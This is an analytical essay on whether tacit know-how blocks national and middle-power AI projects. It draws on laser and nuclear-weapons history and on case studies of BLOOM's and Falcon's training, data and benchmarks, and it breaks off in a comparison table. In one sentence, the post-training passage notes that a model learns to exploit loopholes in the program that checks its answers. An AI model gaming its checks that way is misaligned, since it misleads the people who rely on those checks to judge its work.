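# National and Middle-Power Language Models as Tests of Tacit Barriers to Frontier AI

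## Tacit knowledge and what a national model can show about it

A national language model is a text-generating AI system that a government pays for, supplies with computing power or backs as a national champion. Governments in Europe, Asia and the Gulf have sponsored dozens of them. Almost all have trailed the frontier, meaning the most capable models in existence at a given date. Some people say this is because training a frontier model takes know-how that published papers do not convey. In that case, a state could buy the chips, hire clever graduates, read everything in print and still fall short. The alternative is a more ordinary cause, such as too little computing power.

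National models are the nearest thing to an experiment on whether tacit knowledge is a barrier to frontier AI, because they are attempts by newcomers with public backing. The experiment is messy, though, and most of the results are weaker evidence than they seem.

### Know-how that instructions leave out

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi named this idea tacit knowledge. *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) starts with skills. A cyclist can keep her balance without being able to say how, even if her theory of it is entirely wrong. A medical student can learn the symptoms of a disease from a textbook, but that knowledge is useless until he has learned to recognise them at the bedside. Polanyi argued that skills can be taught only because the pupil makes an intelligent effort to bridge the gap between the instruction and the performance, and in doing so discovers something the teacher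 could not state.

Tacit knowledge contrasts with codified knowledge, which consists of papers, code and logs that a competent stranger can use. Tsoukas, a scholar of organisations, complains that management writers treat tacit knowledge as codified knowledge that hasn't been written down yet, whereas Polanyi meant knowledge that cannot be written down. A looser sense that covers both is enough for asking who can train a frontier model. At least until someone publishes it, know-how that could be written down stops a newcomer about as effectively as know-how that could not.

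In *The TEA Set*, the sociologist Harry Collins (1974) followed seven British laboratories that had built or were building the TEA laser, a gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory had announced in 1970. The equipment cost perhaps £500 to £2,000, and somebody who had already built the simpler version could make another in a few days. Although there was a considerable literature on the laser, nobody Collins spoke to had got one working from written sources alone, and several had tried. Those who succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had taken on somebody from one. One group built what looked to them like an exact copy of a working device, could not make it run, and gave up.

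Part of the trouble was that the successful laboratories did not know which details mattered. A Canadian researcher could see that another group's laser depended on the inductance of its transformer only because he had met the problem before; everyone else thought the part insignificant. One laboratory could not machine its electrodes to the precise curves the source laboratory had sent. Another filed them roughly to shape from templates, and an American one used lengths of banister rail, both with complete success. Reticence was also part of the trouble. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article contains "never enough to enable anyone else to do it".

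Publishing a full recipe removes secrecy, but it can't convey a detail that its authors never noticed. Hiring an experienced person may deal with both problems, though it probably has to be someone who has done the work themselves. Collins wrote in his 1985 book *Changing Order* that nobody succeeded in building a laser when their informant was a "middle man" who had not built one himself.

The TEA laser is good evidence because the inputs were cheap and any physics laboratory could get them, so a shortage of money or parts cannot explain the failures. But Collins allowed that a laboratory might reinvent the device without help, and he noted that a British and a French laboratory had been no more than six months behind the Canadians in building the more complex version.

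Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, sociologists at Edinburgh, applied the argument to a state activity, nuclear weapons design. Their 1995 paper, *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argues that if design stopped and the designers trained no successors, nuclear weapons would in a qualified sense have been uninvented. Later builders would have the physics and the diagrams but would have to reinvent much of the rest.

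The best case for tacit knowledge in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, written for a newspaper audience, is the Soviet programme. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviets a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American design. Soviet designers, who were among the best physicists in Europe and had Stalin's top priority, set out to copy it. They took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. I would not rely too heavily on that figure, because the Soviets also had to produce plutonium in a country wrecked by war, so some of the delay came from missing material rather than missing skill. The same problem arises with language models, where the effects of missing skill are mixed with those of missing chips.

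In the longer version of the argument, a chapter in *Knowing Machines*, MacKenzie concedes three limits. Later programmes can learn from earlier ones how hard the task is. Useful skill also comes from neighbouring fields, such as civilian nuclear power. And there may be simpler routes to a crude device that works. All three points apply fairly well to language models. A newcomer knows that it can be done, can hire from the wider software industry, and can adapt a model someone else has released. The nuclear record also weakens any strong version of the thesis, since MacKenzie counts five states besides the United States that had exploded a bomb and three more that were able to or once had been.

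### Where the know-how would sit in training a language model

Developers first pretrain a language model, which is usually the largest stage of training. The model learns to predict the next token, a small unit of text, across an enormous body of text. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions, reason through problems or use software tools. Some teams train a model from scratch, starting from random numbers. Others do continued pretraining, which means training an existing model further, typically on text in another language. These teams inherit whatever skill went into the original model.

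Before pretraining, a developer has to choose the data mixture: how much web text, code and scientific literature to include, which languages to cover, and how often to repeat documents. The right choice depends on the model's size and intended use, and the full effect of a bad one may show only after the developer has spent the training budget.

The team must also set the hyperparameters, the settings that govern the learning process, such as how far each step adjusts the model. The best values change with scale. Trying twenty values on the full-sized model would be too expensive, so the team trains a series of small models, fits a curve to the results and extrapolates. Papers describe this method, but people tend to learn when to distrust the curve from their own mistakes.

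Once the training run starts, the loss, which measures the model's prediction error, should fall smoothly, but it sometimes jumps. The engineers can wait for it to recover, return to a saved copy of the model and skip the data that preceded the jump, or reduce the step size. The whole cluster sits idle while they decide. Chips also fail. If each one fails on average once in five years, a cluster of 10,000 loses one about every four and a half hours, and because the chips work in lockstep, one failure can halt them all. A team that takes an hour to find the fault and restart loses over a fifth of its computing power, but good automatic recovery can make the loss very small.

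Much of post-training now consists of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. Somebody has to build those tasks and the programs that check the answers. The model learns nothing from tasks it always solves or never solves. If the checking program has a loophole, the model learns to exploit it.

All of this seems likely to involve tacit knowledge. But language models differ from lasers in one large way, which is that training code, settings and logs are files that can be copied perfectly. Releasing them is closer to handing over the laser itself than to publishing an article about it. Copying the files does not reproduce the cluster the code ran on, or the judgement needed to change the settings when the cluster, the data and the budget are all different.

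### A fixed level and a moving frontier

People who argue about tacit barriers often confuse two claims. The first is that missing know-how stops a newcomer from ever reaching a fixed level of capability, such as that of the best model of 2023. The second, which can be true even if the first is false, is that missing know-how stops a newcomer from keeping up as the frontier advances.

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of growing compute efficiency. It treats a model's performance p as a function of the money i that a developer spends on computing power, p = f(i), where f combines the price of hardware with the efficiency of the algorithms. Both improve, so f rises from year to year. The access effect is that any given performance becomes cheaper to reach. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on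 a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that any given budget buys more performance. Developers with the largest budgets benefit from this too, so they stay ahead even as older capabilities spread.

That result assumes that everyone has the same f, which the tacit-knowledge thesis in effect denies. Suppose a newcomer spends as much as the leader but learns every technique two years late. Its curve today is the leader's curve of two years ago, so it will reach every level the leader does, but two years later, and will never catch up. Whether the barrier is lasting therefore depends on the target, because the newcomer can eventually build a model as good as the leader's 2023 model but can never reach the frontier.

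Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) provide the best measurements bearing on this in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* They estimated how much training compute (the number of arithmetic operations in training), release date and developer each account for scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, using 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Over that period, the compute that the major developers needed to reach one low fixed score fell about fifty-fold, while the compute used to train the best model grew by a factor of nearly 5,000.

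Developers differ in efficiency at equal compute. The estimates put DeepSeek at 2.3 times the efficiency of small developers and Microsoft at 60.5 times. But field-wide progress multiplied efficiency by 7.5 between early 2023 and late 2024. If that pace continued and newcomers could absorb the progress, it would offset even a sixty-fold handicap at a fixed level of performance in under four years (7.5 squared is 56). So the fixed-level claim looks weak to me. On the moving frontier, Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of the leaders' performance to compute, and conclude that scale drives the frontier much more than proprietary technique does.

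I think this last step is less secure than it sounds. The data include only models that were finished and released, so they omit training runs that failed for lack of skill. Using 5,000 times more compute also takes engineering skill, and Pilz and colleagues concede in a footnote that access to a lot of compute does not guarantee a powerful model. If know-how is what lets a team use a giant cluster at all, the regression counts its contribution as an effect of compute. The developer effects, by contrast, are too broad a measure of know-how, since they also include the benefits of good datasets and stronger "teacher" models, which a rival could in principle buy or copy.

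### What each explanation of lag predicts

Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* begins by listing what a would-be nuclear state needs besides know-how: fissile material, physicists, computing power, money, and institutions that can run a large construction project. A language model may likewise lag for several reasons, and each leads to different predictions.

| Explanation | What one should see if it is right | What would count against it |
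|---|---|---|
| Tacit know-how | A gap that persists at equal compute and data, and narrows after the team hires experienced people or trains its second and third models | A first-time team that matches the leaders at equal compute, working from public recipes |
| Compute | A gap that mostly vanishes in a comparison with models of equal training compute | Large runs that still score badly for their size |
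| Money | Few trial runs, a small team, no successor model; new funding shortens the lag | Rich projects that trail as far as poor ones |
| Data | Weakness concentrated in the national language or in fields with little text | Equal weakness in English and mathematics |
| Late start | A lag about as long as the delay in starting, steady or shrinking | A lag that grows while the project continues |
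| Different aims | A model that meets its sponsor's goals and never attempted frontier scale | A project that announced a frontier target and missed it |

The effects of limited money, a late start and a lack of tacit know-how are sometimes hard to separate. Money buys experienced people as well as compute, so a rich state that builds a good model by hiring has shown that know-how can be bought, but it hasn't shown that know-how is unimportant. A late start and a lack of tacit know-how are even harder to tell apart, because both handicaps fade with practice. The strongest evidence against a tacit barrier would be a late, inexperienced team with ample compute that did well on its first attempt.

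Different aims deserve more weight than they usually get. *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) finds four recurring reasons why governments want their own AI: security, economic value, fit with local language and law, and influence over international rules. None strictly requires the best model in the world. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) recommends that these countries specialise, align with a superpower, pool their sovereignty or hedge across suppliers, and does not list matching the frontier as an option.

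### Why a small model tests nothing

Mertens and colleagues estimate that a tenfold increase in compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds of a correct answer (the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones). If a leading model scores 70% on some test, its log-odds are ln(0.70/0.30), or 0.85. A national model trained on a thousandth of the compute would have log-odds lower by 3 × 0.79, or 2.37. That gives −1.52, which corresponds to a score of 18% if the national team has all of the leading team's skill.

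Suppose the national team also wastes nine-tenths of its compute through lack of skill, and its score drops to 9%. The national model then trails the leader by 61 points, but 52 of those come from having less compute. A believer in tacit barriers and a sceptic would both have predicted a dismal score, so it gives neither a reason to change their mind.

Correcting for compute to isolate the missing nine points would require the 0.79 to hold across a thousandfold range. A worse problem is that a run this small doesn't test the difficulties in question. For example, a team's use of 100 chips doesn't show whether it can keep 10,000 busy.

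At equal compute, the same clumsy team would score 51% against the leader's 70%, and a lack of compute could not explain the gap. The team also needs roughly equal access to raw data, or a gap might only mean that the leader had better text to learn from. The team should still choose its own data mixture, because that choice is part of the skill being tested.

Even then, one model proves little. Mertens and colleagues find a 41-fold spread in efficiency between the 90th and 10th percentiles of models from the same developer. If the spread is symmetrical, one in ten of the leader's own models would score 55% or lower at that same compute, not far above the clumsy newcomer. Detecting a handicap of that size with any confidence takes a series of models or several teams. Although a weak small model is uninformative, a newcomer's strong model at modest compute is real evidence against the barrier,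 provided it was not derived from another developer's model.

### How much evidence there is

The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, tracks government-backed projects that aim at self-reliance in AI. Its report *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) counts 184 of them in 67 countries by the middle of 2026, up from one in January 2023. Most of these projects build data centres or assemble datasets, so they cannot test skill in training models. Infrastructure made up 80% of the new projects in the first half of 2026.

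About 40% of the projects that produce a model train it from scratch, a new high. Most of the others whose starting point is known adapt a foreign open-weight model, whose parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) anyone can download. About two-thirds of the from-scratch models have fewer than 70 billion parameters. CNAS compares them with Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which has 2.8 trillion, and judges that all the from-scratch models lag far behind the frontier.

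On those figures, roughly one project in seven or eight builds a model from scratch with at least 70 billion parameters. This filter is crude because training compute also depends on the amount of text, and some large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. Still, it narrows the headline count of 184 to a small set of cases where a newcomer attempted a model large enough for failure to be informative. The index also starts in 2023, so it misses BLOOM, a 2022 model that was one of the earliest and largest attempts.

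## BLOOM and open collaboration on a 176-billion-parameter model

BLOOM has 176 billion parameters, slightly more than GPT-3, the OpenAI model that set the standard for the field in 2020. An open research collaboration called BigScience trained it from scratch between March and July 2022 on Jean Zay, a supercomputer funded by the French government. BigScience also published its code, training logs and long notes on what went wrong. Few projects have documented so fully what newcomers did not know at the start and how they learned it.

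### The people and the text

BigScience grew out of a grant of computing time to Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly shared models, and a group of language researchers in France. The project's main paper, *BLOOM* (Le Scao, Fan and colleagues, 2022), reports over 1,200 registered participants and 30 working groups, with hundreds of people contributing directly. But according to Hugging Face's *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training*, only a little over half a dozen of the company's full-time employees ran the training from start to finish, with help from outside engineers and volunteers. One person could usually monitor the final run alone.

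Participants contributed more to the data. The training corpus, ROOTS, held 1.61 terabytes of text in 46 natural languages and 13 programming languages, and about 30% of it was English. Participants found 252 of the sources, many of them at hackathons, and fluent speakers set the filtering thresholds for each language. They filtered for text "written by humans for humans", whereas other projects usually picked documents for their effect on test scores. These sources did not provide enough text for a model this large, so the team added web pages from OSCAR, a public collection, until they made up 38% of the corpus. ROOTS came to about 341 billion tokens, but BLOOM trained on 366 billion because the team repeated some of the text at the end.

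### Rehearsals

BigScience practised first on a 13-billion-parameter model. At one point the model's loss jumped from below 3 to almost 9 and took about 500 steps to come back down. The engineers discussed the cause but never settled on one.

By September 2021 the team was running a 104-billion-parameter trial. Their notes, *tr8-104B-wide*, describe it as an experiment with "no intention to complete it". The engineers expected trouble above 100 billion parameters and gave the model an unusually wide shape to provoke it. Sometimes the loss jumped and never recovered, and at other times it drifted upwards. Hugging Face later called the trial "a complete failure" that had taken several months. That is harsh, because the run was meant to provoke failures, although the team probably hadn't meant to spend months on it.

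One fault was the typical size of the random starting values, which has to shrink as the model gets wider. The team had used the default of 0.02 in Megatron-LM, NVIDIA's public training code. According to *Avoiding, Recovering From and Understanding Instabilities*, a chapter of an engineering guide, the trial could not get past its first few thousand steps until the engineers realised that this was far too large. They cut it to about 0.006, using a formula from a published paper that a newcomer who trusted the default would have had no reason to look for.

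Number formats caused more trouble. The trial ran on older NVIDIA V100 chips and stored numbers in float16, a 16-bit format that cannot hold values above about 65,000. In a very large model, intermediate results can exceed that limit and make the run fail. Another 16-bit format, bfloat16, covers the same range as 32-bit numbers but records fewer digits. Engineers at NVIDIA and Microsoft, who had trained a 530-billion-parameter model, also advised against float16. BigScience could act on the advice only when it got newer A100 chips, which support bfloat16, so it was held back partly by a lack of hardware.

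While trying to fix the float16 failures, the team also tested embedding normalisation, which rescales the numbers representing each token as they enter the model. This made training much more stable but reduced the model's accuracy. In *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?*, Le Scao, Wang and colleagues (2022) tested the step on a model with 1.3 billion parameters, and its average score on 27 English tasks fell from 43.46% to 42.24%, where guessing would score 33.3%. BigScience still kept the step in BLOOM as a precaution. According to the main paper, bfloat16 may have made it unnecessary. A team that had already trained a model of this size in bfloat16 would probably have known, but BigScience, like Collins's laser builders, could not tell which details mattered.

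BigScience chose the wrong activation function, a small calculation repeated throughout the network, for a more trivial reason. It used the older GELU because SwiGLU, a newer version that scored slightly better, seemed to run more slowly. The slowdown turned out to come mainly from a layer size of 5,456, which does not divide evenly into the blocks the chip works in. A different size would have removed most of it. The team recommended SwiGLU for future models.

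BigScience had more success with ALiBi, a method of representing how far apart two tokens are. Most models at the time learned a set of numbers for each position in the text. ALiBi instead weakens the connection between two tokens as the distance between them grows. *Train Short, Test Long* (2021) had introduced it mainly as a way to handle texts longer than those in training, and at the largest scale tested there, it showed no clear advantage at ordinary lengths. BigScience did find an advantage at those lengths, with ALiBi scoring 43.70% against 41.71% for learned positions.

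### Help from people who had done it before

BLOOM's training software, Megatron-DeepSpeed, combined NVIDIA's Megatron-LM with Microsoft's DeepSpeed. It split each layer across several chips, placed successive groups of layers on different chips, and ran several copies of the whole model on different text, all at the same time. One copy of BLOOM filled 48 chips, so the 384 chips in use held eight copies. Anyone could download this software, and BigScience published its modified version.

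The engineers who wrote the software also helped directly. Microsoft's DeepSpeed developers spent many weeks working on what the project needed, and NVIDIA's team gave advice from experience and answered "numerous questions", according to Hugging Face. Olatunji Ruwase of the DeepSpeed team wrote the component that let BLOOM train in bfloat16 while adding up its corrections in 32-bit precision. The developers of PyTorch, the underlying framework, fixed bugs. Ofir Press, who devised ALiBi, co-wrote the study that tested it for BLOOM. Tim Dettmers, whose software library was the source of the idea for embedding normalisation, belonged to the engineering group.

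Several of these people had trained a larger model themselves, unlike the "middle men" in Collins's laser study. BLOOM is therefore weak evidence about whether a team can succeed from documents alone, because its team could question the people who wrote them. However, BigScience got their help without having to hire them away from their employers, who let them contribute to an open project. A government building a secret model, or a commercial rival to Microsoft's partners, might not get the same help.

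Learning also took a lot of computing. Le Scao, Fan and colleagues estimate that the final run produced about 37% of the carbon emissions from all BigScience's computing, and that trial runs, evaluation and other work produced the rest. By that rough measure, the project used 1.7 times as much energy on everything else as on the final run. Meta estimated that total emissions for OPT-175B, its own model of about the same size, were twice those of the final run, so its other work used roughly as much energy as the run itself. Part of the difference may come from older chips and from research that BLOOM did not need, but it is consistent with newcomers needing more practice.

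### The final run and Meta's logbook

The two months before the training run were the hardest part. The A100 chips arrived at the last moment, the grant had a time limit, and the engineers were still debugging the new bfloat16 component. Some faults appeared only when they started all 48 machines together. For example, the software hung until they split the model's parameters into smaller groups and changed how the software launched work on the chips.

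According to BigScience (2022), training started on 11 March 2022 and went surprisingly smoothly. One or two chips failed each week. The team saved a copy of the model every three hours and kept four spare machines ready, so each failure erased an hour and a half of work on average, or 1–2% of the week in total. A software deadlock and full disks caused several stoppages of five to ten hours. The training loss spiked once and recovered quickly. At its fastest, the system reached half of the chips' theoretical peak speed, the team's target.

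Meta had more trouble with OPT-175B. Its engineers trained the model between November 2021 and January 2022 on roughly 1,000 A100 chips and published a 114-page logbook of the run. *opt 175b*, a set of technical notes on the run, estimates that the job made progress only 52–59% of the time. Like BigScience in its trial, Meta struggled with float16. BigScience's final run needed less human intervention than Meta's.

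This comparison weakens the idea that established laboratories had a private method for keeping large runs stable in 2022. Meta had money, staff and long experience with language models, and it still lost weeks. BigScience was not necessarily more skilled, since it ran fewer than half as many chips, used a better number format, and started after others had made the same mistakes. Both runs also used far fewer chips than the clusters of 10,000 or more that frontier developers later used.

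The logs put some of this experience in writing for others. ML Engineering's *Resources* (2024) lists BigScience's records of the 104-billion-parameter trial and the final run, alongside Meta's logbook and one from the Chinese model GLM-130B. A newcomer in 2023 could learn in an afternoon of reading that float16 was a mistake, which BigScience had taken months to find out.

### How good the model was

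BLOOM roughly matched the original GPT-3 in English, about two years later. The best evidence comes from HELM, a benchmark that put many developers' models through the same English tests with five worked examples each. BLOOM was about as accurate as the original GPT-3 but less accurate than OPT-175B, newer models from Microsoft and Anthropic, and InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions.

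The project's own comparison with OPT-175B was more favorable to BLOOM. On seven tasks from SuperGLUE, a set of English comprehension tests, BLOOM generally trailed OPT when given no worked example. With one example, it led on four tasks and matched OPT on the others. But both models' average scores were close to chance on most of these tasks, so several of those leads may be noise, and HELM's ranking deserves more weight.

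BLOOM's programming results were mixed. HumanEval tests whether a model can write short programs that work when run. BLOOM solved 15.5% of the problems on its first attempt, nearly the same as GPT-NeoX, a 20-billion-parameter model from the volunteer group EleutherAI. Given 100 attempts at each problem, BLOOM solved 55.5% and GPT-NeoX 41.2%. The main paper describes BLOOM's results as similar to those of "similar-sized" models, but BLOOM was nearly nine times as large as GPT-NeoX. Codex, which OpenAI had specialised for code, solved 28.8% on the first attempt with only 12 billion parameters.

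BLOOM did better in translation, one of its intended uses. Given one example translation, it scored 45.0 from English into French on the Flores test, compared with 42.0 for a small specialised translation model. It scored under 2 between Swahili and Yoruba, two languages for which ROOTS contained little text.

BigScience then produced BLOOMZ by multitask finetuning, which means training a finished model on many tasks written out as instructions. It used 83 datasets covering 46 languages. On tests of inference and sentence completion in several languages, BLOOM had scored close to chance without worked examples, and BLOOMZ scored well above it. The gains levelled off after 1 to 6 billion tokens, less than 2% of the number used in BLOOM's pretraining. On HumanEval, a coding test, the first-attempt score fell to 12.1%. BLOOM had evidently gained the ability to do many of the other tasks in pretraining,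 so its poor scores without examples understated what it could do. Its lack of multitask finetuning probably also explains part of its deficit against InstructGPT.

### What held BLOOM back

Covering many languages probably hurt BLOOM's performance in English more than any engineering mistake did. BigScience's tests on 1.3-billion-parameter models allow a rough comparison of its choices because they all used the same average score in English.

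| Choice made for BLOOM | Score with the alternative | Score with BLOOM's choice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALiBi, not learned positions | 41.71 | 43.70 | +1.99 |
| Embedding normalisation, not none | 43.46 | 42.24 | −1.22 |
| GELU, not SwiGLU | 42.95 | 42.79 | −0.16 |
| Many languages, not English only | 41.72 | 38.55 | −3.17 |

The two choices that more experience might have corrected lowered the score by a combined 1.38 points, less than ALiBi raised it. These figures may not hold for a model over a hundred times larger, and the multilingual test used 13 languages rather than BLOOM's 46. A large model may also be able to learn more languages with less loss of English performance. But OPT-175B was about the same size as BLOOM and concentrated on English, so the language mixture is the most likely reason OPT-175B scored higher on HELM.

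The same tests allow a rough comparison of skill at equal scale. BigScience's English model with 1.3 billion parameters scored 43.46 after training on 300 billion tokens. EleutherAI's model of that size scored 42.94, and OpenAI's scored 45.30. Le Scao and colleagues thought that better data most likely explained OpenAI's lead, but they could not check because OpenAI had not released its data. They also had to guess the size of OpenAI's model from its scores. If they guessed correctly, a first-time team came within two points of OpenAI, and the remaining gap was probably due to the team's choice of training text.

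In absolute terms, BigScience's largest mistake was making BLOOM too large for its computing budget, a mistake the whole field shared. A developer with a fixed amount of computing can train a large model on little text or a smaller model on more. BigScience chose BLOOM's size by fitting a curve to its own smaller runs, and the curve agreed with one OpenAI had published in 2020. After training had begun, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published the Chinchilla result, named after the model that demonstrated it. They found that developers had been making their models too large and recommended roughly 20 training tokens per parameter.

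BLOOM's 176 billion parameters were trained on 366 billion tokens, or 2.1 tokens per parameter. This took about 6 × 176 billion × 366 billion, or 3.9 × 10²³ operations. At 20 tokens per parameter, training compute equals 120 times the square of the parameter count, so the same compute would have suited a model of about 57 billion parameters trained on 1.1 trillion tokens. ROOTS held less than a third of that many tokens. The team could not shrink the model mid-training, so it repeated 25 billion tokens, which raised the ratio from 1.9 to 2.1.

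This was due more to bad timing than to a lack of skill. BigScience followed the best published advice, which was wrong. DeepMind's researchers presumably knew the better answer for some time before outsiders did, an advantage that a single paper could remove. Meta made the same mistake. The compute reported for OPT-175B implies at most 2.3 tokens per parameter, so the error cannot explain why BLOOM trailed OPT, though it helps explain why BLOOM was soon unimpressive for its size.

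A small team ran the training against a deadline set by the grant, and nothing in the engineering record suggests that the 30 working groups slowed it. Collective governance had more influence on the data. BigScience asked some providers for permission, let any group of three or more fluent speakers propose a language, and refused to tune the corpus to benchmarks. In an earlier test, a 13-billion-parameter model trained only on an older version of OSCAR scored below an OpenAI model that was probably half its size, and the team blamed poor English text. ROOTS used a newer version of OSCAR and mixed it with many chosen sources. BigScience did not publish a comparison of ROOTS with a corpus selected for test scores, so it is unknown how much, if at all, those principles lowered the model's scores.

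## Falcon and the UAE's hired foreign team

Abu Dhabi hired experienced people, whereas BigScience had borrowed them from other organisations. The Technology Innovation Institute (TII), an Abu Dhabi government research centre, trained three Falcon models from scratch, with 7, 40 and 180 billion parameters, and released them in 2023. Falcon-180B took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train, nearly ten times as many as BLOOM, and its developers ranked it among the three best language models in the world. Engineers from a French start-up wrote the training software and ran the training, and most of them left within months of finishing. Falcon is therefore evidence about whether a rich state can buy know-how and whether it keeps any after the people it hired leave.

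### The team from LightOn

In December 2021 TII signed an agreement with LightOn, a start-up in Paris. TII (2021) said it would draw on "LightOn's know-how in large language models" to build its own expertise. Governments rarely say so openly that they are buying know-how. The announcement did not include a price.

The first product was Noor, a 10-billion-parameter Arabic model that TII launched the following April. TII's *Technology Innovation Institute Announces Launch of NOOR* (2022) calls it the largest Arabic language model to date. TII and LightOn had already built this smaller model together when work on Falcon's software began in August 2022. Falcon's training ran from December into the first half of 2023.

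*The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (Penedo, Malartic et al., 2023) lists five of its nine authors as employees of LightOn and the other four as employees of TII. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (Almazrouei, Alobeidli et al., 2023) lists all 14 of its authors, including those five, under TII, but it also records who did what. Baptiste Pannier and Daniel Hesslow wrote the training software, and they ran the pretraining with Julien Launay. All three came from LightOn. Launay shared the leadership with Ebtesam Almazrouei and Mérouane Debbah of TII, and TII's own researchers did much of the work on data.

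The hired engineers seem to have learned their trade outside the leading laboratories. Pannier had worked at Samsung's AI laboratory in Paris and joined LightOn only in 2021, according to his conference biography, *Baptiste Pannier*. Hesslow and Launay had co-written a study of model design with Le Scao, the first author of the BLOOM paper. A company announcement, Silicon Canals' *Adaptive ML Raises $20M to Help Companies Build Unique GenAI Experiences*, credits the group with work on BLOOM as well as Falcon. None of these accounts mentions a job at OpenAI or Google. If they are complete, TII hired people with experience that could be gained in a few years at a start-up and on an open project.

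### Rented chips

TII rented its chips from Amazon Web Services (AWS). Falcon-40B used 384 A100s, the same number as BLOOM, and Falcon-180B used up to 4,096. TII chose the cheaper version of the A100, which has 40 gigabytes of memory. The connections between machines carried 50 gigabits per second for each chip, a quarter of what the best clusters offered.

If the chips ran at half their theoretical speed, the Falcon-180B training run would have taken about 6.7 million chip-hours. At an assumed rent of $2 to $4 per chip-hour, that would cost roughly $13 million to $27 million, which many governments could afford. The estimate excludes trial runs, salaries and whatever LightOn charged.

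The cheaper hardware made the engineers' work harder. A simple, popular way to train large models is to spread the parameters over all the chips and have each chip fetch what it needs, but this worked badly over the slow connections. Pannier and Hesslow also found the available open software too limited, so they wrote their own, called Gigatron. It divided the work among the chips in the same three ways as BLOOM's software.

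AWS did not reveal which of the rented machines were close together, so Gigatron measured the speed between every pair and gave neighbouring machines the parts of the model that exchanged the most data. Some faulty chips corrupted calculations without reporting an error, so the team ran large test multiplications at every start to find them. A newcomer could quickly understand these fixes, but it is harder to know in advance that they will be needed. The team also had help from AWS engineers, including Olivier Cruchant.

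The team also adapted published designs to its hardware. As a model generates text, it stores numbers called keys and values for every earlier token. A standard model of Falcon-180B's shape would store a separate set of keys and values for each of its 232 attention heads, the parts that relate each token to earlier ones. A method published in 2019 shares one set among all the heads, which saves a lot of memory but is awkward when a layer is split across several chips. Falcon-180B split each layer across eight chips and kept eight sets. For a passage of 2,048 tokens, this cut the stored data from about 10 gigabytes to 335 megabytes.

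Published accounts of earlier models helped the Falcon team keep training stable. Papers on GPT-3, OPT and BLOOM had all reported trouble with the float16 number format. Falcon used bfloat16 from the start, and Almazrouei and colleagues found training stable more or less immediately. They counted nine loss spikes while training the 40B and 180B models. After each one they went back to a saved copy of the model and skipped a billion tokens, a remedy Google had described for PaLM. Falcon needed very little time to apply lessons that BigScience had taken months to learn. But some of the people on Falcon had also worked on BLOOM, so it isn't clear how much of the time saved was due to the published papers and how much to their own experience.

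### RefinedWeb

Under the Chinchilla rule, a model of 180 billion parameters needs about 3.6 trillion tokens, more than ten times the size of BLOOM's corpus. Most developers thought web pages alone made poor training text, so they mixed in curated sources such as books, scientific papers and forum discussions. Those sources take a lot of labour to prepare and run out quickly. The Falcon team tried to clean web text well enough for it to supply most of the training data.

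The result was RefinedWeb, a corpus of about five trillion English tokens drawn from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The team first blocked adult and fraudulent sites, extracted the main text of each page and discarded pages in other languages, which left 48% of the documents. It then removed repetitive or garbled pages and stray lines such as navigation buttons, which left 23%. Finally, it removed duplicates, which left about 12% of the original archive. One method, MinHash, compares short fingerprints of documents to find near-copies, and another finds any run of more than 50 tokens that appears elsewhere word for word. TII publicly released 600 billion tokens of RefinedWeb.

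To test the corpus, Penedo and colleagues trained small models with identical designs and settings on different texts. They trained each 1-billion-parameter model on 27 billion tokens and each 3-billion-parameter model on 60 billion. They scored each model by its average accuracy on six English tasks, with no worked examples in the prompts.

| Training text | 1 billion parameters | 3 billion parameters |
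|---|---|---|
| The Pile (mostly curated) | 53.4% | 57.9% |
| C4 (web) | 55.7% | 59.6% |
| OSCAR 21.09 (web) | 55.0% | 59.1% |
| RefinedWeb before filtering | 52.7% | 57.4% |
| RefinedWeb after filtering only | 54.3% | 58.2% |
| RefinedWeb, filtered and deduplicated | 56.2% | 59.8% |

RefinedWeb beat The Pile, the most popular public collection of curated text, by 2.8 and 1.9 points. Its lead over C4 was too small to be meaningful, since scores varied by about 0.7 points by chance. But C4 has only about 360 billion tokens, a tenth of what Falcon-180B needed. RefinedWeb's main achievement was matching C4's quality at fourteen times the size.

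Most of RefinedWeb's advantage over The Pile came from careful cleaning, which weakens the comparison as evidence against curated text. When the team ran The Pile through the team's filters and removed duplicates, the smaller model's score rose from 53.4% to 55.2%, closing nearly two-thirds of the gap. The tasks also covered ordinary English and left out programming, where The Pile would probably have done better than RefinedWeb. In a later test, Almazrouei and colleagues replaced part of the web text with books, technical papers or conversations. None of these raised the score significantly, and large shares of books or technical text lowered it.

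The team built RefinedWeb largely with published methods, although choosing data is often supposed to be where tacit skill matters most. The quality rules came mainly from DeepMind's paper on its Gopher model, and much of the deduplication followed another published study. The team adjusted these methods and ran them on up to 20,000 processor cores. The final mixture was 84% web text, and the rest was books, conversations, code and technical writing.

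### How close Falcon-180B came

Almazrouei and colleagues compared Falcon-180B's scores with those OpenAI had published for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The first four tests below cover common sense, science questions and academic knowledge. The scores for HumanEval, the coding test, come from a separate comparison in the same paper.

| Test | GPT-3.5 | Falcon-180B | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 85.5 | 89.0 | 95.3 |
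| Winogrande | 81.6 | 87.1 | 87.5 |
| ARC Challenge | 85.2 | 87.8 | 96.3 |
| MMLU | 70.0 | 70.6 | 86.5 |
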